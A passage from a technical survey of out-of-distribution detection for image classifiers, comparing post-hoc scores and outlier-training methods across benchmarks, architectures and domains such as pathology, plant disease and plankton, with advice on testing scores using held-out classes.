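| Outlier exposure | 8.53 / 98.30 | 21.12 / 95.55 | 58.10 / 85.19 | 74.22 / 65.70 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.32 / 98.92 | 13.11 / 97.14 | 47.55 / 88.46 | 65.62 / 80.18 |

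The results for the ordinary networks agree to within a point, so the test sets and architecture can't explain the gap in the last two rows. The gap probably comes from the choice of outliers and the details of the fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowers AUROC by 10 points compared with MSP on the ordinary network. It lowers AUROC by 16 points on a ResNet-18 and raises it by 15 on a DenseNet, so its effect also depends on the architecture.

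Accuracy also fell much more. On CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning reduced it from 94.84% to 88.15% for the Wide ResNet and from 94.03% to 91.82% for the DenseNet. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) treats the trade-off between accuracy and detection as the main problem.

Some of the gains from training look small next to those from a better post-hoc score. LINe, a successor to DICE that also prunes activations, had an FPR95 of 35.16% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 DenseNet, compared with 64.37% for energy fine-tuning. In a test with ten ImageNet classes as ID data, DICE on the ordinary network had an FPR95 of 46.30%, compared with 45.23% for energy fine-tuning, and a slightly higher AUROC.

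### Gradient regularisation

Sharifi and colleagues propose adding a penalty on how sharply the energy score changes with the pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\nabla} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID},\, S(x)\ge s_{\text{in}}}\big\|\nabla_x S(x)\big\| + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers},\, S(x')\le s_{\text{out}}}\big\|\nabla_{x'} S(x')\big\|$$

The subscripts restrict the gradient penalty to images already on the correct side of their margin. This penalty keeps the score nearly flat around those images, so small changes to them are less likely to push their scores across the threshold. The energy penalties move the scores of the other images.

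On the Wide ResNet, this lowered the FPR95 of energy fine-tuning from 13.11% to 7.95% for CIFAR-10 and from 65.62% to 58.26% for CIFAR-100. It also recovered 1.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. An extended version, GReg+, clusters the outliers and trains on the lowest- and highest-scoring images from each cluster. It lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 further, to 48.12%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 83.06%.

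The gradient penalty also improved outlier exposure on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, from 21.76% to 18.79%. But the penalty may not suit ODIN, because flattening the energy score around ID images could weaken the response to pixel changes that ODIN's input step relies on.

### The confidence loss, tested with ODIN

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had already trained networks to make uniform predictions on outliers. Their confidence loss includes the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the network's prediction. This divergence equals the outlier exposure term minus the constant $\log K$, so the two terms have the same gradient, and the methods differ mainly in where the outliers come from.

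This work is especially useful here because it tests the same trained networks with two scores. The next table shows AUROC for AlexNet, an older, fairly small network, before and after adding the confidence loss. The SVHN network used CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and the CIFAR-10 network used SVHN images.

| Training data | OOD set | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (used in training) | 88.0 → 100.0 | 89.1 → 99.2 |
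| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 89.4 → 100.0 | 90.5 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 89.8 → 100.0 | 91.8 → 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (used in training) | 71.0 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 59.2 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 56.3 → 51.5 | 71.9 → 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 49.6 → 13.5 | 70.9 → 57.2 |

When training improves or worsens detection with MSP, it also does so with ODIN. This makes sense because the training loss acts on the gaps between logits, which both scores use. Training with house numbers as outliers taught the CIFAR-10 network to detect house numbers but made it worse at detecting every other OOD set.

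Lee and colleagues attribute this failure to outliers that cover too little of the range of inputs the network might receive. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside the classifier to produce images near the edge of the ID data. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, this lowered FPR95 for LSUN from 86.0% to 60.9% with MSP, and ODIN generally improved detection further.

The GAN method's loss weight, batch size and learning rate were originally chosen separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images from that set. When Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method with one network for all OOD sets, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

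### VOS makes outliers from activations

Collecting suitable outliers can be difficult, and generating realistic images is hard. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate penultimate activations instead:

1. Estimate the class means and the shared covariance matrix, as for Mahalanobis distance.
2. Draw 10,000 vectors per class from the resulting Gaussian distributions and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
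3. Pass it through the last layer to get logits, and compute its energy.
4. Train a small extra network, whose only input is the energy, to tell virtual outliers from ID images.

The virtual outliers stay fairly close to the classes. With 512 independent directions, the least likely of 10,000 samples has a Mahalanobis distance from its class mean only about 12% larger than that of a typical sample. There may be no image that produces such a vector, so it isn't clear how well the virtual outliers represent real unfamiliar objects.

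Du and colleagues use the extra network's output as the score. It ranks images exactly as energy does if it always rises with the energy score, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will. Compared with energy on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, VOS lowered average FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87% on a Wide ResNet and from 27.44% to 22.47% on a DenseNet. Accuracy on the Wide ResNet fell by 0.16 points.

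DICE does about as well as VOS on the DenseNet, without retraining. In the original DICE experiments, it had an AUROC of 95.24%, compared with 95.33% for VOS, and an FPR95 of 20.83%. The two papers give identical MSP and ODIN figures for this network, so the comparison is probably fair. Du and colleagues don't report ODIN or DICE on networks trained with VOS, so we don't know whether combining VOS with either score would help.

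VOS can also detect unknown objects within an image. On an object detector trained on PASCAL VOC, with OOD images from MS-COCO, its AUROC was 88.70%. Energy on an ordinary detector scored 83.69%, and outlier exposure with real images scored 90.18%. Replacing the virtual outliers with Gaussian noise gave 85.98%, so nearly half of the improvement over energy didn't require outliers near the classes.

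### CIDER and NPOS shape the activations for KNN

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) introduced CIDER, which places the activation vectors on a sphere. One part of its loss pulls images of the same class together, and the other pushes the classes apart. KNN suits such a network because it compares only directions. Like VOS, NPOS trains on artificial outliers in activation space, but it doesn't assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution.

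Ding and colleagues compared both with ordinary training on ResNet-18 networks, using KNN throughout. The values are near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 |
| CIDER | 90.71 / 94.71 | 73.10 / 80.49 | 80.58 / 90.66 |
| NPOS | 89.78 / 94.07 | 78.35 / 82.29 | 84.37 / 94.83 |

Even with the score they were designed for, CIDER lowers near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 7 points and NPOS lowers it by nearly 2. This may be because pulling a class tightly together discards differences within the class that would help to recognise a similar unknown object. CIDER's only clear gain is on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10.

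NPOS does better on ImageNet-200, where it gains 2.8 points on near-OOD images and 1.7 on far-OOD. But SCALE on an ordinary network reaches a near-OOD AUROC of 84.84%, slightly above NPOS with KNN. With KNN as the score, ELogitNorm beats both methods in five of the six comparisons, though it wasn't designed specifically for KNN.

The comparison doesn't include ODIN, energy or DICE for either method. If a network is trained only with losses on the directions of its activations, it has no last-layer weights for these scores to use. To compute them, someone would first have to fit a linear classifier to the activations, and the results would depend on how they trained it.

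### ISH, the training version of SCALE

ISH comes from the same paper as SCALE. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ISH as a re-weighting method that applies the analysis behind SCALE during training. Because ISH grew out of SCALE, gains measured with SCALE alone would be weak evidence of gains with other scores. There seem to be no results for ISH with ODIN or DICE.

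Ding and colleagues note that using SCALE during training has limited success on small benchmarks. The CIFAR-10 results they cite appear to come from applying SCALE post hoc to an ordinarily trained network, so they don't directly measure ISH.

### Combining outlier training with other scores

*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) combined outlier training with scores that use the activations. Its loss penalises the sum of the absolute differences between an outlier's probabilities and $1/K$. To prevent overconfident predictions on ID images, a second penalty keeps their average confidence close to the network's training accuracy.

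They report that this training improves both Mahalanobis distance and GRAM. Neither penalty acts directly on what these scores measure, so the training must also have changed the activations usefully. This is the broadest evidence that gains from outlier training can carry over to other scores, though the training was a modified version of outlier exposure, not the original.

ODIN should also benefit for a reason besides the smaller gaps between an outlier's logits. Lee and colleagues examined how strongly individual pixels affected the predicted class. With ordinary training, the effects were strong for both ID and OOD images, but with the confidence loss they were strong only for ID images. With this loss, ODIN's input step should therefore raise ID scores much more than OOD scores, at least for OOD images similar enough to the training outliers.

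The effect on DICE is harder to predict. Most of these methods predate it, and nobody seems to have tested it directly on the resulting networks. A network can learn to lower an outlier's energy score by giving strongly negative weights to the units that outliers activate. DICE could drop some of these weights, undoing part of what the network learned. If ID images rarely activate those units, the weights' average contributions are close to zero, but DICE would probably still drop the weights at 90% sparsity.

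### Do the gains depend on similar test images?

The main objection to outlier training is that the network may learn to recognise the kind of outlier it was trained on, which helps only if the test images are similar. The CIFAR-10 network trained against house numbers is a clear example. Lee and colleagues found a more extreme one when they gave outliers their own class instead of training for uniform predictions. When they used the probability of not belonging to that class as the score, AUROC was 99.8% on SVHN but 5.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

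Hendrycks and colleagues argue that outliers need to be varied but don't have to resemble the test images. When they trained an SVHN classifier with photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers, its AUROC for detecting icons, including emojis, rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, using more CIFAR-100 classes as outliers raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, from 78.5% with ten classes to 85.1% with 30. Adding more classes after that barely changed it.

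The icon result shows that outlier exposure can help with a new kind of image, but it is an easy case. House numbers look so unlike ordinary photographs that the network may only have to learn what digits look like. The same approach won't work when familiar and unfamiliar objects share most of their features. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10, which they attribute to a lack of variety.

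Near-OOD results can be especially misleading. Liu and colleagues report that energy fine-tuning raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images from 87% to 94%. But CIFAR-100 was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was also the source of the outliers. Removing the exact CIFAR images almost certainly left other pictures of the same kinds of object, so the network had probably trained against many of the "unknown" classes. The outliers probably also included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes such as dogs and cars, and training on those as outliers teaches the network to be unsure about its own classes.

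In the ImageNet test by Sharifi and colleagues, the gains from energy fine-tuning were uneven. The outliers came from the 990 ImageNet classes outside the ten ID classes. Compared with energy on the ordinary network, fine-tuning lowered FPR95 from 54.0% to 18.4% on iNaturalist but only from 52.5% to 50.2% on SUN, and raised it from 46.6% to 49.3% on Places. Nearly four fifths of the average improvement came from iNaturalist. This fits the objection, although Sharifi and colleagues didn't measure how closely each test set resembled the outliers.

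More recently, Han and colleagues argue that a detector can still perform poorly when its training outliers differ from real OOD images. Their method, designed for models that match images with text, therefore keeps updating its descriptions of unfamiliar objects during use. They also cite earlier findings that many auxiliary outliers don't help, that some may do harm, and that mixing outliers to make them more varied improves training.

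These are good reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how much of a reported gain comes from resemblance. To measure that, one would keep the network, loss and test sets fixed, change only the outliers, and report several scores each time. Hendrycks and colleagues varied the outliers but relied mainly on MSP. Lee and colleagues tested both MSP and ODIN, but used only one real outlier set for each network in those tests.

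## Checking the choice on other architectures and data

Most of the results so far come from convolutional networks, usually residual ones, that classify CIFAR or ImageNet photographs. Many people now start from a vision transformer or a pretrained model that matches images with text, and their images may show leaves, tissue or plankton. The usual ranking of the scores changes in several of these settings.

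### The last features of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. In a ResNet, the penultimate activations come from a ReLU, so none of them is negative. A vision transformer has no ReLU at that point. It usually ends with layer normalisation:

$$z_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i - m}{s} + \beta_i$$

Here $h$ is an image's feature vector before this step, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $h$, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned constants. Unless the $\beta_i$ are large, many of the activations are negative.

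ReAct's clipping then limits activations only from above. Suppose the limit is 1. An activation of 4 with a weight of 1 adds 4 to a logit before clipping and 1 after it. An activation of −4 with a weight of −1 also adds 4, but clipping does not change this contribution.

In principle, the problem is worse for DICE. If the normalised features average to zero over the training images, the mean activation of unit $i$ is $\beta_i$, and DICE ranks the weights by $W_{ki}\beta_i$. Because $\beta_i$ is the same for every image, the ranking gives no information about which units distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

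Layer normalisation also restricts the length of the activation vector. With every $\gamma_i=1$ and $\beta_i=0$, the 768-dimensional activation vector of a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, always has length $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$. The learned values of $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ let the length vary more, but energy and MaxLogit probably still benefit less from short OOD activation vectors than they do on a ResNet.

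These arguments don't predict the results very well. On the ViT-B/16 that Guglielmo and Masana tested, DICE beat energy by 3 points of AUROC and ReAct beat it by 7. But on Swin-B, another transformer, DICE did far worse than energy. Negative activations are a reason to test DICE and ReAct before using them, but not to rule them out.

### Krumpl's four transformers

To supplement their ResNet-50 study, Krumpl and colleagues tested the same 21 scores on four ViT-B/16 networks, using the same eight OOD sets. All four networks were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but with different recipes. AugReg relies on augmentation and regularisation, MAE first trains the network to fill in hidden patches, DeiT is designed to need less data, and SAM optimises for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

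The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. KNN, Relative Mahalanobis and GRAM held up fairly well, while the scores that reshape activations got much worse. Krumpl and colleagues report the results only in plots and call the study preliminary.

Comparing four networks trained with four different recipes can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training. DeiT's recipe includes MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing, and MixUp and CutMix hurt ReAct badly even on a ResNet-50. A score that does worse on another architecture than on a ResNet can still be a good choice, because other scores may drop more. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, ReAct's AUROC was 8 points lower on the ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50, while energy's was 12 points lower.

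KNN isn't a safe default either, since it did worse than MSP on the DeiT network that Demirel and colleagues tested.

### Logit scores on vision-language models

The standard score for CLIP, Maximum Concept Matching, applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names and takes the highest probability. Liang and colleagues point out in the LogitGap paper that this is the same computation as MSP.

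On CLIP, energy did worse than MSP and LogitGap, probably because it depends on the overall level of the similarities. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with one or four labelled images per class and reported that LogitGap still improved detection. They didn't run ODIN or DICE on CLIP, so MSP and LogitGap are the natural scores to try first.

### Pathology slides

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested 40 existing detectors and their own, ZIO, on more than 14,700 slides. The known classes were the two most common subtypes of lung cancer. The OOD slides showed either cancers of other organs or tissue with a different stain.

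The features came from two vision-language models for pathology. TITAN produces one vector for a whole slide, and CONCH produces one for each small patch. Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these vectors for the existing detectors. ZIO needs no training. For each class, it averages a text description with the features of one example slide. Its score is the highest similarity to any class, which is MaxLogit with these similarities as the logits.

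This table gives AUROC for pancreatic cancer slides from two collections, CPTAC and TCGA. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far the activations lie from the main directions of the training data.

| Method | Whole slide, CPTAC | Whole slide, TCGA | Patches, CPTAC | Patches, TCGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.89 | 80.66 | 64.44 | 48.46 |
| ODIN | 78.07 | 72.28 | 65.43 | 45.19 |
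| Energy | 80.35 | 80.40 | 60.57 | 44.43 |
| KNN | 80.86 | 78.14 | 49.31 | 70.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.08 | 95.28 | 61.84 | 83.75 |
| ViM | 87.43 | 89.16 | 72.07 | 80.13 |
| LogitNorm training | 78.46 | 77.81 | 68.93 | 59.41 |
| Outlier exposure | 83.61 | 87.69 | 78.37 | 68.74 |
| ZIO | 96.57 | 97.23 | 96.49 | 88.78 |

ZIO performed best throughout, and Mahalanobis was the best of the standard scores on whole slides. Energy had no advantage over MSP, which makes sense with two classes if the mean logit stays near zero. The logits are then $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$, and MSP, MaxLogit and energy all rank slides by the gap $\Delta$. ODIN's temperature can't change that ranking, so its worse performance on whole slides presumably comes from its input perturbation. Kahya and colleagues show DICE's average only in a plot.

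Outlier exposure, with kidney cancer slides as outliers, outperformed maximum softmax probability (MSP) in all four columns. LogitNorm made detection worse on whole slides but better on patches. The patch results also differ greatly between the two collections, even though the disease is the same, so results on slides from one source may not hold for another.

ZIO's lead over the other detectors is partly due to a difference in classifiers. Kahya and colleagues chose a ResNet-18 because most detectors were designed for residual networks, but a ResNet-18 finds patterns among neighbouring values, and the order of the numbers in a feature vector has no meaning. On the CPTAC slides, MaxLogit reached 80.51% with this classifier and 91.04% when the logits were similarities to the text descriptions alone, so changing the classifier's last step helped more than most changes of score did.

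Mahalanobis also lost much of its advantage on harder tests on lung tissue. Its AUROC was 72% and 74% on two sets of non-cancerous lung tissue, compared with 98% and 97% for ZIO, and 80% on rare lung cancers, compared with 87% for ZIO.

### Plant disease

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) used 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five known classes: healthy leaves and four leaf diseases. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Three of the retraining methods used the same 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five classes and AUROC on three OOD sets.

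| Training | Score | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary | Energy | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | Highest output | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | MSP | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Energy | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | Output of that class | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

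On the ordinary network, energy and MSP are both close to guessing on cars and worse than guessing on flowers, which doesn't support Shah's description of energy as a meaningful improvement over MSP. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs helped a lot without using any outliers, and it slightly raised accuracy.

Shah names energy fine-tuning as the best practical method and treats the extra class as an upper bound, because the extra class needs labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning also need to know which training images are outliers, so the extra class seems a fair competitor, and it performed best. That result may not carry over to more varied data, because nearly everything looks different from a close-up of an apple leaf. Lee and colleagues found that an extra class failed badly on CIFAR-10 when house numbers were the only outliers.

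Shah didn't run ODIN or DICE but tried a version of KNN, the cosine distance to the five nearest training images. On flowers, its AUROC was 81% with the ordinary network and 98% after energy fine-tuning. Retraining therefore also improved a score that the loss didn't target. The gain was much smaller than the 55 points measured with energy, since KNN was already fairly good before retraining.

The same comparison gives MSP an AUROC of 58% on flowers rather than 41.5%, though KNN beats MSP at either value. The two values add up to almost 100%, so one of them may have been computed with the sign of the score reversed.

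### Continual learning

In continual learning, a network receives its classes in batches and must learn new ones without forgetting the old. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 batches and trained a small ResNet-32. After each batch, the classes seen so far counted as ID and the classes still to come counted as OOD.

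They combined 15 learning methods with 14 post-hoc scores. They then added LogitNorm, outlier exposure or PixMix to six of the learning methods and tested all 14 scores again. The table shows MSP's AUROC with ten batches and, in brackets, the average accuracy over training.

| Learning method | Ordinary | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far, retrained each time | 74.5 (76.3) | 75.9 (76.4) | 76.9 (72.6) | 76.5 (77.3) |
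| Replay: keeps 2,000 old images | 64.8 (54.4) | 68.5 (56.8) | 71.7 (54.1) | 68.0 (56.5) |
| BiC: replay, then corrects the logits | 64.7 (62.0) | 66.9 (37.8) | 72.1 (55.9) | 67.9 (63.2) |
| iCaRL: classifies by nearest class mean | 62.8 (57.7) | 62.4 (41.2) | 55.2 (24.9) | 65.7 (62.0) |
| LwF: imitates the previous network's outputs | 61.3 (45.6) | 60.6 (42.5) | 59.4 (26.3) | 64.4 (47.3) |

Only PixMix improved both detection and accuracy in every row. LogitNorm lowered BiC's accuracy by 24 points while raising its AUROC by 2. Outlier exposure gave the largest AUROC gains, which came with Replay and BiC, but it lowered accuracy in every row.

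Gupta and colleagues found that the simplest scores were the most reliable. MSP, MaxLogit, energy and entropy (how evenly the softmax spreads its probability) did well with most learning methods, while Mahalanobis usually did badly.

Their tests also add to the scarce evidence on how DICE performs when training changes. With Replay, both DICE and ReAct improved after LogitNorm but still trailed MSP, MaxLogit and ODIN. DICE and ReAct also benefited from outlier exposure when the learning method was Replay or BiC. That gain was widespread, as all 14 scores reached an AUROC above 70% with those two methods.

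The scores that need training statistics were at a disadvantage here. Gupta and colleagues refit them after each batch using only the newest classes. For Mahalanobis, they kept the old class means even though the network's features had since changed. These results are therefore weak evidence of how DICE or Mahalanobis would perform with access to all the training data.

### Plankton

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divided 92 categories of underwater images into three groups. The 54 most important kinds of plankton were the known classes, 26 rarer or less important kinds were near-OOD, and 12 categories of bubbles, particles and other debris were far-OOD. The study also used seven ordinary image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives AUROC and FPR95.

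| Score | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.41 / 35.29 | 93.54 / 37.32 | 87.58 / 47.38 |
| ODIN | 94.19 / 32.26 | 92.72 / 35.48 | 96.78 / 15.53 |
| Energy | 94.73 / 23.63 | 87.53 / 57.44 | 94.05 / 36.48 |
| DICE | 95.09 / 26.89 | 90.22 / 35.57 | 89.68 / 34.80 |
| KNN | 94.85 / 32.87 | 95.17 / 28.38 | 98.13 / 10.08 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40 / 44.58 | 96.67 / 21.44 | 99.98 / 0 |
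| ViM | 96.26 / 23.08 | 97.57 / 13.82 | 99.97 / 0.01 |

ViM was best overall. Energy and DICE did well on unfamiliar plankton, where DICE is often weak, but energy was clearly worse than MSP on bubbles. ODIN was the best of the four logit-based scores on the ordinary datasets. Those datasets matter least in practice because their images, such as house numbers, are not expected in a plankton sample. Choosing a score based on them would have favoured Mahalanobis, which had the highest FPR95 in the table on other plankton.

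Han and colleagues trained nine architectures and reported each score on the architecture where it did best in the test. This overstates how well every score works, and readers can't tell from the results which score to use on a particular network. They trained all the networks with ordinary cross-entropy, so the study doesn't show whether changing the training would help.

### A small check with held-out classes

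The plankton benchmark is a good model for a test on one's own data, because its OOD images show things the camera actually records. If a dataset has classes that are too rare or unimportant to train on, they can serve as OOD data with no extra work. Otherwise, one can leave out some classes, train a second network on the rest with the same recipe, and compare the scores on that network, using the omitted classes as OOD data. Mondal and colleagues used dozens of networks to tune parameters this way, but one or two are enough for a rough comparison.

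None of these studies specify how many classes to hold out. Ten is reasonable if the dataset has 50 or more. If two scores were equally good, a given one would win on at least nine of ten classes only about 1% of the time. With five classes, it would have a 3% chance of winning on all five. The classes should be chosen at random, because hand-picked ones may be unusually easy. About 100 images per class are enough, because an AUROC near 85% then has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

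Holding out a class from a two-class problem would leave only one, so the OOD images have to come from elsewhere, like the other cancers Kahya and colleagues used. A five-class problem like Shah's needs a different approach, such as leaving out each class in turn.

MSP, energy, KNN and Mahalanobis are good scores to run first. They need little tuning and use different information: the gaps between logits, their overall level, the directions of the activations, and the distances from the class means. It's also worth collecting a hundred or so junk images of the kind the system will receive, such as blank or badly blurred frames. Here is an invented result for a classifier of 60 bird species, with ten held out:

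| Score | Mean AUROC, held-out species | Species on which it beats MSP | AUROC, junk images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84 | – | 90 |
| Energy | 82 | 3 of 10 | 86 |
| KNN | 86 | 7 of 10 | 97 |
| Mahalanobis | 88 | 9 of 10 | 98 |

This result would justify switching from MSP to Mahalanobis. KNN's lead on the held-out species is weaker evidence, since seven or more wins out of ten happen by chance 17% of the time. If Mahalanobis had won on the junk images but lost on the birds, the choice would depend on which kind of input is more common or does more harm when missed.

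If energy does poorly, the logits are worth checking before trying DICE or ReAct, since both usually end with an energy score. Logit vectors with very small norms need a lower temperature, and MSP or LogitGap is a better choice if the mean logit varies between images. If energy does well and the activations come from a ReLU, DICE and ReAct are worth adding. An AUROC far below 50% often means the sign of the score is wrong.

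If all four scores are close to 50% on the held-out classes, another score is unlikely to help much, and trying different features or training makes more sense. If KNN or Mahalanobis already works well, retraining should have to beat that result rather than MSP's.

Pretraining can make the check too optimistic. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so for a network pretrained on it, a held-out species may be closer to the pretraining data than a truly new object would be. Distance scores probably benefit most from this. Where possible, some of the held-out classes should be absent from the pretraining data.
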